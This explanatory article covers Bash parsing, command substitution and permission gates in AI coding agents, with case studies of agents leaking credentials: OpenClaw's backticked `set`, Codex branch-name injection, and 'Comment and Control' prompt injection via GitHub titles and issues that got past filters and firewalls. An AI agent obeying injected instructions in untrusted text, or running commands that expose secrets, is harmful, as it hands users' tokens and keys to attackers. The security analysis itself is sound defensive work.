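# Command parsing and tool-permission failures in AI agents that run shell commands

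## How an agent's text becomes a running command

An AI agent that works in a terminal is a language model connected to a shell, the program that interprets a line of text and starts the programs it names. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. People use them to edit code, run tests, search files and file bug reports, and the model does much of this work by writing command lines. The model itself produces only text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the rest of the agent, the ordinary software that feeds the model text, offers it tools, checks its requests and carries them out.

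Harnesses vary greatly in size. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest that Barbaste and colleagues examined, is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is Bash, the usual shell on Linux. Claude Code has 43 tools. In both, a string that the model wrote goes to a shell, which treats any string it receives as a program.

### From the model's output to the shell

A tool call begins as structured model output that names a tool and gives its concrete arguments. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) calls this a tool proposal. In an example from Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a user asks for the Python files in the current directory. The model replies with a sentence for the user and a block that names the tool `bash` and gives it one argument, the string `ls *.py`. The command doesn't run until the developer's application takes the string out of the block and writes it to a Bash process that it keeps open.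 The application collects whatever the command prints, including error messages, and sends it back to the model as the result. The model then requests another command or answers the user. Because the Bash process stays open, directory changes and newly set variables carry over to the next command.

The harness checks each call before running it. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) builds a small harness from scratch that decodes the response, checks each call's identifier, and validates the tool's name and the shape of its arguments. If a response contains a call to a nonexistent tool followed by a valid call, the harness rejects the first without running anything, runs the second, and returns two observations in the original order, each tied to its call. The loop ends when a response contains no calls or the harness reaches a stop condition.

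These checks cover only form, and any string is valid in a bash tool's command field. The approval gate determines whether the command should run. This part of the harness compares the proposed command with a set of rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. If the gate lets the command through, Bash parses it without any information about what the model intended.

That last handover, from the harness to Bash, matters most when a command contains prose. To post a comment, an agent writes the comment, puts it in a command line, and puts the command line in a structured call. The structured format delivers every character intact to the harness, but Bash then applies its own rules to those characters.

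### How Bash reads a line

According to GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the official Bash manual, Bash reads the line, breaks it into words and operators, groups these into commands, performs expansions, sets up any redirection of input and output, and executes the result. Spaces separate words, and operators such as `|` and `;` connect or separate commands. Expansion replaces certain patterns with something else before the program starts. In `ls *.py`, Bash finds two words and replaces the second with the names of the matching files. If the directory holds `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`, the program `ls` receives those two names as its arguments instead of `*.py`.

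Expansions happen in a fixed order, which GNU's *Shell Expansions* sets out:

1. Brace expansion, which turns a list in curly braces into several words.
2. Home-directory shorthand, variables, arithmetic and command substitution, working from left to right.
3. Word splitting, which can break the results into more words at the spaces.
4. Filename expansion, as with `*.py`.
5. Quote removal.

Command substitution requires Bash to run one command before it can finish reading the line that contains it. The syntax is `$(command)` or, in an older form, backticks around the command. According to GNU's *Command Substitution*, Bash executes the inner command in a subshell (a separate shell process), removes any newlines at the end of its output and puts the rest where the substitution stood. The manual marks the backtick form as deprecated, but Bash still runs it.

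Quotes switch off some of this, and single quotes switch off more than double quotes. According to the GNU manual, single quotes keep every character literal, but a single quote cannot appear between single quotes, even after a backslash. Double quotes keep spaces, asterisks, pipes and semicolons from having any effect. However, according to GNU's *Double Quotes*, the dollar sign and the backtick keep their special meaning, the backslash keeps part of its own, and the exclamation mark keeps its meaning when a feature for recalling earlier commands is on. Bash therefore treats a sentence in double quotes as a single word but still fills in variables and runs commands inside it.

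English text is easier to put in double quotes, because an apostrophe, as in "doesn't", would end a single-quoted string early. Text about software also often contains backticks, because Markdown, the markup language that GitHub and most chat models use, puts them around the names of commands, files and variables to show them as code. Bash runs whatever is between backticks as a command, even inside double quotes.

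### One issue title, passed two ways

Take an invented program, `post-issue`, which publishes its argument as the title of a new issue on a public bug tracker. An agent has found that a column named `date` shows the wrong time zone. The model writes a sensible title, formats the column name as Markdown would have it, and puts the whole title in double quotes:

```
post-issue "Wrong time zone in `date` column"
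```

Bash breaks the line into two words, the program's name and the quoted title. It then reaches the expansion stage, finds backticks in the second word, and runs `date`, a standard program that prints the current time. Suppose the output is `Wed Jul 26 16:27:34 EEST 2023`, as in a tutorial by Baeldung, a programming site, that runs the same substitution inside double quotes. Bash inserts the output, leaves its spaces alone because the substitution sits inside double quotes, removes the quotes and starts `post-issue` with this argument:

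```
Wrong time zone in Wed Jul 26 16:27:34 EEST 2023 column
```

The tracker publishes that. The damage is only a silly title, but a program ran that nobody had meant to run, and its output went into a public post without passing through the model. The timestamp appears in neither the model's output nor the string that the gate examined, because the program generated it after the model had written the command and the gate had checked it.

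If the column had been named `user_id`, Bash would have looked for a program with that name, found none, printed an error and inserted nothing, leaving a gap in the title of the posted issue. Words missing from a posted comment are a fairly good sign that a shell processed the text before it was posted.

Now the harness passes the same title as an item in an argument list:

```
["post-issue", "Wrong time zone in `date` column"]
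```

An argument list is the set of separate strings that every program receives when it starts, and much of Bash's work is building that list from a line of text. Here the harness passes the finished list directly to the operating system. Because no shell reads the title, the backticks are ordinary characters and the tracker shows the title as the model wrote it. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, a security firm's post about remote code execution (RCE), recommends starting programs this way. It contrasts two Python calls, one that takes a list with the shell disabled and one that builds a single string and enables the shell.

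Argument lists also have limits. A program may treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, so Trail of Bits also advises placing the separator `--` before any text from outside. If the program being run is Bash, with a command string as its argument, Bash still parses that string as a shell command.

Single quotes would also have protected this title, as would storing it safely in a variable first, because Bash does not perform further substitutions on a variable's value. In an example from Baeldung's tutorial, a variable is set in single quotes to text containing `$(date)`, and a later command that uses the variable prints that text unchanged. But both remedies require the model to quote correctly every time it writes a command, which the argument list makes unnecessary.

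Terminal agents keep the shell because much of their usefulness depends on pipes, redirections and chains of commands, which are shell features. Listing files, filtering the list and saving the result takes one line in Bash but several tool calls without it.

### Environment variables, and why keys are in them

When a program starts, it receives a second set of strings, called the environment. According to the Linux manual page *environ(7)*, these strings have the form `name=value` by convention, and a child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment. Some of them affect how programs behave. `PATH`, for instance, lists the directories in which the shell looks for a program. The Bash Reference Manual's *Environment* page explains that when Bash starts, it marks each variable it finds in its environment for export, and the commands it executes inherit them.

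If a developer sets an environment variable that holds an access key and starts an agent from the same terminal, the harness inherits a copy of the variable. So do the Bash process that the harness opens and every program that Bash starts, unless something along the way removes it. In the example above, `date` would have started with the developer's access key in its environment, even though it didn't need it.

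Developers keep keys in environment variables so that a script can refer to a key by the variable's name without containing its value. The file can then go into version control, or to a colleague, without the key. Anthropic's sample request for the bash tool does this, taking its API key from `$ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. The sample puts the variable inside double quotes, and it works only because the shell still replaces a variable with its value there. Anthropic also says the bash tool provides access to environment variables.

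The arrangement protects a key from people who read the source code, but not from a program running on the same machine under the same account. Standard, everyday commands print the environment, and even `ps`, which lists processes, can do so. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs the usual forms of `ps` without asking but prompts the user when an option could make it print environment variables.

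### Gates judge the text, sandboxes limit the process

Most terminal agents sort commands with three lists, according to *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026). A denylist names commands that the harness refuses, an allowlist names those that run without approval, and everything else goes to the user or, in some newer designs, to a second model that judges the command. In Claude Code, the corresponding rules are deny, ask and allow. The harness checks them in that order and applies the first rule that matches, so a deny rule for every `aws` command also blocks a harmless listing command, even if a narrower allow rule covers it.

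The harness, not the model, enforces these rules. Anthropic explains that project instructions telling the model to avoid a command affect what it attempts, but not what Claude Code permits. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) also distinguishes guidance in the model's context from enforced permission rules, and states that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

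A rule matches text. Chen and Lin formally define a deny rule as a yes-or-no function of a command and its arguments, and note that the command's effect on the machine is determined only when it runs. A gate can better anticipate that effect by parsing the line much as Bash would. Claude Code splits a line at its operators and requires every part to be allowed before the line runs without a prompt. It also applies deny and ask rules to commands inside a substitution, so a deny rule for `date` would have blocked the command containing the issue title. But the gate then relies on its own parser, and tests in *ParseGap* (2026) found that a checker and Bash can split the same command differently.

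The fallback is to ask the user, which is not a strong safeguard. Chen and Lin cite a 93% acceptance rate for approval requests and conclude that the ask list largely becomes a second allowlist. A stray command substitution is also unusually hard to spot in an approval prompt, because a column name in backticks looks like correct formatting to someone who reads Markdown all day.

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on a running process and any processes it starts, controlling which files they can read or write and which network addresses they can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, permission decisions are made before a command runs and are based on the command string, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. Codex has the same two layers. OpenAI's *Agent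 approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what a command can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default, local commands in Codex have no network access and can write only in the current workspace.

Both companies, in their documentation, and Trail of Bits treat isolation as the more reliable of the two controls. Anthropic supplies a sample command checker for developers who build on its bash tool, but describes it as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and says the real control is running the session inside a container or a virtual machine. However, a sandbox's protection depends on its settings, and a sandbox would not have corrected the issue title, because `date` reads no protected file and a developer who wants the agent to file issues has to let it reach the tracker.

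### Mistakes and injected instructions

No attacker was involved in the issue title error. The model was doing what the user had asked but chose the wrong quotes. Such mistakes come from formatting habits, so they can recur wherever an agent puts Markdown on a command line. The shell then runs whichever word happens to be between the backticks.

The other cause is prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from the user. *Authority Is Not a String* classes the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. It classes file contents, command output and any configuration file that a project contributor can edit as untrusted. The model reads all of this together in one transcript. The paper concludes that a harness should treat every tool call as an untrusted request and check it against permissions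 stored outside the conversation. OpenAI warn that an agent with network access or web search may fetch untrusted instructions and follow them. Chen and Lin assume an adversary who can dictate the agent's commands and has read its denylist.

The two kinds of fault need different remedies. Correct quoting, or passing arguments as a list, removes the first kind completely but does almost nothing about the second, since an injected command can be well formed. Training a model to resist injected instructions does not change how it quotes arguments. A sandbox applies the same limits to a command whatever the reason it was issued.

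A stranger's text can reach a shell without persuading the model of anything, if the model or the harness copies it into a double-quoted string during ordinary work. Security engineers knew this as command injection long before language models. Although an attacker supplies the text, the fault is in the quoting, and correcting the quoting fixes it.

### Three conditions for a public leak

Most bad commands fail or do something trivial. For one of them to put a secret on a public page, three things have to be true together:

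1. **A command reads the secret.** It may print the environment, open a credentials file or run a program that does either along the way. Nobody need have intended it.
2. **The secret is within that command's reach.** The key is in the environment the command inherited, or in a file that its account and its sandbox let it read.
3. **An outbound channel is open.** Some route carries the output off the machine to where other people can see it.

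The issue title case met two of these conditions. A command ran and its output went into a public post, but this was harmless because the command only read the clock. All three conditions held when an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, published its environment variables.

Removing any one condition prevents the leak. Quoting, argument lists and approval gates address the first by keeping the command that reads the secret from running. Taking the secret away removes the second. According to OpenAI, Codex's cloud version makes configured secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code's sandbox can unset chosen variables before each command. Of the three remedies, only taking the secret away doesn't require anyone to foresee what the command will look like or where its output will go.

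Network limits address the third condition. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that they must be combined with file limits. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out private keys, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Anthropic's guide to isolation methods warns that any approach that allows outbound traffic can still leak data the agent can read. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI allows its own agents to reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

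The list of expected destinations can include public sites, such as a bug tracker or a code-hosting site, because the agent's work requires them. A network filter can't distinguish a comment that the agent posts there with the user's own account from legitimate traffic. Redacting secrets from tool output before the model sees it, which Anthropic recommends for other reasons, also doesn't help in a case like the issue title, because the shell puts the output directly into the post.

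## The OpenClaw agent that published its environment variables

On 5 March 2026, GoPlus, a blockchain security firm, reported that an agent running on OpenClaw had posted its environment variables to GitHub. The agent was filing an issue during an automated task. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, the generated text contained the word `set` in backticks. Bash treated the backticks as command substitution and ran `set`, which put more than 100 lines of output into the issue, including Telegram keys and authentication tokens.

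Only secondary reports of the leak are public. Coinlive took the story from BlockBeats, another cryptocurrency outlet, which took it from GoPlus. Searches in English and Chinese found no statement by GoPlus, no copy of the issue and no reply from OpenClaw's maintainers. Penchan's *An AI Agent can work for you* apparently tells the same story, but it gives no date or source, so it doesn't corroborate the other reports. The mechanism is easier to believe than the particulars, because Bash does process such a line as described.

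### From a formatted word to a public page

Nobody has published the sentence that contained `set`, but the model almost certainly used the backticks to format the word. `set` is a Bash command, a Python collection type and a keyword in database queries, and a writer used to Markdown would put any of these in backticks.

The text then became part of a Bash command line, which Coinlive doesn't reproduce. Double quotes around the text would explain the result, as would a heredoc (a block of lines that the shell feeds to a command as input) with an unquoted end marker. The text can't have been in single quotes, and if it had no quotes at all, the posting program would probably have rejected the extra words.

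When run without arguments, `set` prints the name and value of every shell variable; with arguments, it changes the shell's settings. Besides the environment, the printed list includes unexported variables and ones Bash keeps for its own use, such as its version number, so many of the 100 lines were probably harmless. Because `set` is built into Bash, a rule about which program files may start would not have stopped it.

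The Telegram keys were accessible because many people talk to their OpenClaw agent through a Telegram bot, and the harness needs the bot's token to log in. CoClaw, a third-party guide, recommends keeping that token in OpenClaw's environment file rather than its main configuration file, where it might end up in a backup or a screenshot. That advice is reasonable for those risks, but if the harness passes its whole environment to the commands it starts, a command that files a GitHub issue also receives the Telegram token.

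Bash replaced the word with the output and started the posting program, probably `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. The program had a login that allowed it to post, and nothing in the text it received marked the 100 lines as different from the sentences around them. The agent may not have noticed the extra lines, since a successful post normally returns little more than the new issue's address. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write Bash commands that carry awkward text. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing runs ended with the exit code for success.

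### What is missing from the account

Neither Coinlive nor Penchan reports who owned the agent, how long the issue stayed up, or whether anyone used the keys. The model, the OpenClaw version and the approval settings are also unknown. Coinlive calls the event a command injection, which usually implies an attacker, but it doesn't describe one. Penchan writes that no hacker was involved, which fits the mechanism.

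What happened to the keys matters because deleting an issue doesn't cancel a token that someone has copied. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27003* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, anyone with a Telegram bot's token can impersonate the bot and take over its access to Telegram's programming interface. The owner has to revoke the token and issue a new one, and many owners don't. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, found 181 secrets in public repositories named after Clawdbot or Moltbot, OpenClaw's earlier names. When it published the count, 65 still worked, and 30% of those were Telegram bot tokens. Those secrets leaked because people had uploaded their agents' workspaces, a more ordinary mistake than the one in this incident.

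It is also unclear whether the model wrote the whole faulty command or a script inserted the model's text into a command that a programmer had written earlier. The second is the most natural reading of GoPlus's warning against concatenating shell commands. How much correct quoting could have helped depends on which happened.

### The same slip by people and other agents

Programmers made this mistake before agents did. *A reminder to use single quotes when writing commit messages* (Eren, 2023) describes putting a function's name in backticks inside a double-quoted message for Git, the version-control program.

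The best evidence on agents is the survey that Li and colleagues made before they built their test. They collected 86 incidents from their own sessions, 50 with Codex and 36 with Claude, and screened 412 public reports, keeping 17 in which the model itself had built a faulty command. The public reports include cases from Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, another open-source agent. One report, on Claude Code's tracker, concerns quoting trouble when the agent passes Markdown to `gh`. Li and colleagues describe corrupted text, failed commands and repeated repair attempts, but no published secrets. They chose the incidents to cover different mechanisms, so the counts don't measure how often agents make the mistake.

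In *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of OpenClaw security problems reported on GitHub and Reddit, execution flaws make up 11.7% of the classified weaknesses. The figure covers only what people reported, and they may never report an accident that leaves just a gap in a sentence.

### Passing the text without a shell

GoPlus's first recommendation was to replace concatenated shell commands with API calls, which send requests directly to GitHub. If there is a tool for creating issues, with separate title and body fields, the harness can send both to GitHub as data. The backticks around `set` then produce code formatting, which was their purpose. This stops the leak at its first step, because no command reads the secret.

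It fails if the agent makes the API call from the terminal, because Bash would expand the text in the same way before the command-line program sent it. An agent with both a posting tool and a shell can still post through the shell unless the gate blocks posting commands there.

An argument list gives the same protection when the harness starts `gh` directly. Li and colleagues inspected the code of six agent systems and found that OpenHands splits a command into arguments and starts the program without a shell, while Codex passes the command string to a shell. Structured calls can still contain the wrong text. In a small trial of typed operations, where the model fills in fields and writes no shell code, 11 of 36 programs failed, most often because the model had copied the markers around the requested text into the text itself. An error like that would leave stray markers in a post, but it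 wouldn't run `set`.

A file suits agents that have to keep using the terminal. `gh` can read an issue's body from a file, so that the command line contains only the file's name. How the text gets into the file matters, however. In a guide to safe command-line patterns, re-cinq warns that Bash expands variables and runs substitutions inside a heredoc unless the end marker is in quotes. An invented issue written the safe way looks like this:

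```
cat > body.md <<'EOF'
The `set` command fails on the second run.
EOF
gh issue create --title 'Second run fails' --body-file body.md
```

The quotes around the first `EOF` keep the body literal. Bash still interprets the title, because it is a command-line argument to `gh`, so a title that contains a word in backticks needs its own single quotes. If a line in the body matches the end marker, the block closes early. A harness avoids this by writing the body to disk with its own file tool instead of the shell.

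Even then, the file may not contain exactly what the model wrote. *Agent `gh pr create --body-file` corrupts Unicode on Windows*, a bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, describes an agent whose dashes and arrows came out garbled in the text of a pull request (a proposed change to a project). This is much less serious than a leaked token.

### Correct quoting

Quoting acts on the same link as the API call, but it has to be right every time. Li and colleagues' 56 tasks give an indication of how often it is. One task is to create a file with an exact text that includes `date` in backticks, an apostrophe, double quotes and a line break. The obvious command runs `date` and ends the string early. When Bash read each command once, the six strongest model configurations passed between 91.1% and 100% of the tasks. These are good benchmark results, but they are less reassuring for an agent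 that posts all day with keys in its environment.

Success rates fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across eight configurations when a second shell read the same commands inside double quotes, as can happen when an agent works on a remote machine or in a container. Even on tasks with ordinary text, they fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points. Telling the models about the extra shell recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points for six configurations and nothing for the other two, so a warning in the prompt is at best a partial fix.

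Escaping worked better when the harness did it. When it escaped each command as it entered the second shell, all 448 results matched those from a single shell, though the 33 commands that had been wrong from the start stayed wrong. If a script inserted the model's text into a ready-made command in March, proper escaping in that script would have prevented the leak. If the model wrote the whole line, the harness could not have repaired it safely, because Bash uses the same syntax for a word in accidental backticks and an intentional command substitution.

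The escaping must also follow the shell's rules. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55249*, an OpenClaw plugin escaped text for JSON, a common data format, and then passed it to a shell. The quoted result looked safe, but command substitution still worked inside the quotes.

### Leaving the shell nothing to print

Giving the command only the environment variables it needs protects other secrets even if the quoting mistake remains. GoPlus also recommended this, calling it least privilege. Bash would still have run `set`, and the issue would still have contained a long list of variables, but not the Telegram token, which isn't needed to file a GitHub issue. A sandbox that gives the command a masked value in place of the token would also keep the real token out of the issue.

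Three days before the leak report, GoPlus told OpenClaw users to revoke credentials they didn't need, according to ChainCatcher's *GoPlus* (2026). The warning was about a separate flaw in OpenClaw's gateway, but a revoked key is also useless to anyone who finds it in an issue.

The remedy can still leave secrets exposed. The posting program needs a GitHub login, and if that login is in a variable, `set` prints it with the rest. `gh` can keep the login in the system's credential store, which `set` doesn't read. The harness also has to clean the environment on every route to a shell. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41357* (2026), OpenClaw's sandbox for remote machines passed its full environment to the programs it started before version 2026.3.31, and certain non-default connection settings could then expose the variables. Tools other than the shell can also expose secrets. Microsoft (2026) found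 that Claude Code's GitHub action removed secrets from Bash's environment, but its file-reading tool could still reach them. Anthropic has since closed that gap. Controlling the environment also helps block injected variables. OpenClaw has had a flaw, listed in GitLab's *GHSA-w9cg-v44m-4qv8* (2026), that let such variables run code before a command.

### Checking the post before it goes out

A check on outgoing text works only after the shell has expanded the command and before the text reaches GitHub. Before expansion, the command contains the word `set` but not the secrets. The natural place for the check is a wrapper around the posting program that receives the expanded text and compares it with the values of the secrets on the machine.

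Such a wrapper would very probably have caught this leak, because nobody was trying to disguise the tokens and they appeared in the text exactly as they did in memory. It would miss a credential it had no record of, or one written in another form. In *Agent was able to print Runtime secret*, a Cursor user describes a filter that hid a secret when the agent printed it directly but missed a re-encoded copy. The wrapper also works only if the agent cannot post without going through it.

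GoPlus also advised disabling high-risk execution modes, which Coinlive doesn't specify, and having a person review critical operations. An approval prompt before the command runs could stop the leak at its first step, but only if the approver noticed the backticks, which is harder in a long command. According to *OpenClaw*, an advisory republished by the security company Corgea, OpenClaw's approval screen could shorten a very long command while the harness kept the full version to run.

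The gate can check for substitutions so the approver doesn't have to, and OpenClaw's maintainers had already worked on this. GitLab's *GHSA-3hcm-ggvf-rch5* (2026) describes an allowlist that missed backticks inside double quotes, the pattern that probably caused the leak. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.2.2, before GoPlus's report, but Averlon's *CVE-2026-28470* notes that the check applies only if the user has turned approvals on. The check also missed substitutions in unquoted heredocs until version 2026.4.22, according to Corgea's *OpenClaw's exec allowlist analysis rejects shell expansion in unquoted heredocs*. Even an up-to-date OpenClaw with approvals on could therefore have let the command through in March if it used an unquoted heredoc.

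A preview of the finished post would make the reviewer's job much easier, because they wouldn't need to know Bash to see that 100 lines of variables don't belong in a bug report. But the harness would have to prepare and publish the text in separate steps, and someone would have to be there to check it, which an automated task is usually meant to avoid.

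## GitHub text that reached the shells of hosted coding agents

In the OpenClaw leak, the agent itself wrote the text that Bash misread. Coding agents connected to GitHub also handle text from other people, and on most public projects anyone with an account can open an issue or propose a change. In the spring of 2026, security researchers published two findings in which such text exposed credentials. In OpenAI's Codex, the setup code put a branch name into a shell command without involving the model. In agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, the model read a title, an issue or a comment and then chose the harmful commands itself, so the repair that works for Codex does very little for them.

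### A branch name in Codex's setup code

A Codex task starts from a branch, a named line of work in a repository. The hosted version of Codex opens a container (an isolated environment on a server), copies the repository into it and logs in to GitHub with an OAuth token, which lets an application act for a user without the user's password. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), Codex mishandled the branch name during this setup, so a specially written name could add commands to the one Codex was supposed to run.

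Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, made the flaw public on 30 March 2026. In tests, its researchers ran commands in the container, extracted the GitHub token and sent it out through the task's output or a network request. The press accounts mention no thefts from real users.

This was ordinary command injection into a command that the harness composed itself, so neither training the model nor adding an approval gate would have helped. Codex removes configured secrets before the agent starts work, but the injected commands ran during setup, when those secrets are still available. However, the accounts mention only the GitHub token, not the configured secrets.

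Daniel Vaughan's *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, says that the attacker needed write access to the repository. Someone with that access can already change the code, but the stolen token belonged to whoever ran Codex on the branch and could also open that person's other repositories. SiliconANGLE reports that one malicious branch name could have affected several users of the same project, and that companies often give Codex broad permissions. A contractor with access to one minor repository might therefore have reached private code elsewhere in the company. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers could hide the added commands from view in the user interface, so inspecting the branch name would not have been a dependable defence.

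Vaughan lists four affected products: the ChatGPT website, the command-line program, the software development kit and the extension for code editors. A single flaw probably affected all four. SiliconANGLE explains that the last three store login credentials on the developer's machine, and that an attacker could use these credentials to repeat the attack through OpenAI's servers. CXO Insight ME's *BeyondTrust Phantom Labs finds critical OpenAI Codex vulnerability* (2026) places the flaw in Codex's cloud environment. If the flaw was there, Codex CLI's sandbox, which limits commands on the developer's own computer, was irrelevant to it.

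### What OpenAI changed

BeyondTrust told OpenAI about the flaw in late December 2025. SecurityWeek says OpenAI quickly fixed all the reported issues, but doesn't say when. The fixes were in place by the time BeyondTrust published its findings.

OpenAI improved its input validation and shell escaping, which keep injected commands from running. It also tightened control over the token inside the container and reduced the token's scope and lifetime, so that an injected command that still ran would give an attacker less access.

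A validator rejects branch names that break a rule, while escaping marks the special characters in a name so that Bash treats them as ordinary ones. Git allows branch names to contain several characters that are also shell syntax, so a validator that accepts every legal name lets shell syntax through, and a stricter one will occasionally reject a real branch. Correct escaping handles every legal name safely, as does passing the name in an argument list.

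### Agents inside automated build systems

Most large software projects run their tests automatically whenever someone proposes a change. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. A configuration file in the project, called a workflow, lists the jobs to run after a given event, such as a new pull request or a comment on an issue. GitHub then runs the jobs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine.

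According to Microsoft, a runner may hold the repository's contents, a GitHub token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing software packages and keys for outside services, depending on the workflow. Any of these may be there for a good reason. For example, a job that publishes a new release has to log in to the service where it publishes.

In a conventional workflow, a programmer fixes the steps in advance. A stranger who opens an issue may trigger them but normally can't choose them. When the workflow starts an agent, the model reads the issue and decides what to do next, with whatever tools and secrets the job has, so the stranger's text can affect which commands run.

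The arrangement is common. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in such workflows, used GitHub's code search in September 2026 to count the files that refer to each vendor's ready-made agent. It found roughly 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. These figures count files, and many of the workflows may run only for trusted people.

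GitHub and the vendors restrict who can start an agent that has access to secrets. According to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, the copies of a repository in which outsiders usually prepare their changes. This protection applies to workflows started by the ordinary `pull_request` event, but workflows started by `pull_request_target`, or by someone opening or commenting on an issue, run with the main repository's secrets. Tenki, a company that sells a code-review tool, notes that the Claude Code and Codex actions run only for users with write permission unless the project changes a setting. Projects that use an agent to sort bug reports have an obvious reason to change it, because the agent needs to read reports from the public.

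### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that worked on agents from three vendors: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine coding tasks; and GitHub's Copilot Agent, which works on issues that a developer assigns to it. Guan had worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, including Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong.

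Guan started with Claude Code Security Review. An instruction in a pull request's title led the model to run a command and include the output in its review, which the action then posted as a comment on the pull request, as designed. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Guan's first demonstration ran only a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether the technique could reach a GitHub token or its own API key, and Guan showed that it could.

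Gemini CLI Action posted its API key in an issue comment. Across the three agents, the researchers obtained Anthropic and Gemini keys and several GitHub tokens. Lyons adds that any other secret in the runner's environment was also accessible, including those that a project or its parent organisation had defined for other purposes. A project might have added the code reviewer without considering that the same job had access to its cloud login.

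The name "Comment and Control" is a play on command and control, the term for the servers through which attackers direct machines they have broken into. Guan needed no such server, because the instructions arrived through GitHub and the secrets left in a GitHub comment that the attacker only had to read. A network filter lets such a comment through like any other. Lyons also reports that an attacker could remove the traces from the pull request afterwards, so maintainers who find nothing suspicious there can't conclude that nothing leaked.

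Copilot Agent was harder to attack in one respect, because a person had to assign the issue to it. But the page that person saw didn't show the instructions, so assigning the issue was hardly informed approval. Guan's attack also got past all three protections that GitHub had added around the running agent: a filter on its environment, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall.

### Bounties without advisories

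All three vendors confirmed the findings. Anthropic received its report in October 2025, and in November it raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first called the Copilot report a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. It classified the problem as a known limitation of the architecture, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

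Anthropic and Google made modest repairs. Anthropic blocked one command, but Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle with different wording, though Guan hadn't tried to bypass the fix completely. Google added warnings to Gemini's instructions but did not change the agent's tools. Anthropic also updated its documentation to say that the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is meant only for trusted pull requests. The documentation recommends a GitHub setting that holds workflows from outside contributors until a maintainer approves them. This is useful for an agent that reviews pull requests, but it depends on the maintainer noticing what the agent will read.

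None of the vendors published a security advisory or requested a CVE entry for the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* notes that many companies learn about vulnerable software from automatic scanners that look for CVEs, so they could miss this flaw. Workflows often name an exact version of each action they use, and Guan knew of users who had stayed on a vulnerable one. The Next Web acknowledges that flaws of this kind fit badly into a system made for faulty code, but an advisory could still state, for example, that a new version removes a command the old one allowed.

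### The same defaults in other projects

A separate team, from Novee Security, presented a follow-up at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Novee attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own repositories, where the agents ran in their default configurations. A single GitHub issue from a stranger was enough to start each attack. In the worst case, an attacker who takes over such a repository can alter software that the vendor's customers then install.

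Novee also looked beyond the vendors and found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. That is far fewer than the thousands of workflow files that *GitInject* counted. But neither SC Media nor Underhill explains how Novee searched, so the figure is better evidence that other projects copy the defaults than of how many do.

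The vendors did more this time. Anthropic issued several patches while the researchers were still reporting problems, and assigned a CVE. Google rated its flaw 10.0, the maximum severity, and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, even though the change broke existing set-ups. OpenAI reorganised the workflow in its own repository. Underhill traces the flaws to assumptions in the harnesses about what the agents could trust. That is encouraging in one way, because a vendor can change a harness more reliably than it can change how a model reacts to text.

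### Why an issue can't be validated like a branch name

Codex needed the branch name only to tell Git which branch to use, and nobody has a good reason to put a second command in it. Programmers can therefore define which names are acceptable. They can also work out exactly which characters to escape, because Bash follows published rules. With these protections in place, a hostile name produces an error or selects an oddly named branch.

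No such rule applies to GitHub issues. People write them in ordinary language, often with commands and error messages, and they legitimately ask each other to run something and post the result. Whether such a request is acceptable depends on who makes it and what the result contains. A filter can look for phrases from known attacks, but an attacker can use different words, and a filter strict enough to block every request for action would also block most bug reports.

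Escaping doesn't protect a model's input either. Bash always treats a dollar sign as an ordinary character when a backslash precedes it, but no mark reliably makes a model treat a sentence in its input as plain text. A harness can label the issue as untrusted, and Microsoft recommends telling the model that issues, comments and file contents are data and never instructions, though it describes this as a way to reduce noise and block simple attacks. The Next Web cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, with success rates above 85% for attacks that adapted to the defences. Newer models may well do better, but a project that keeps its publishing token where the agent can access it needs a lower failure rate than any of these.

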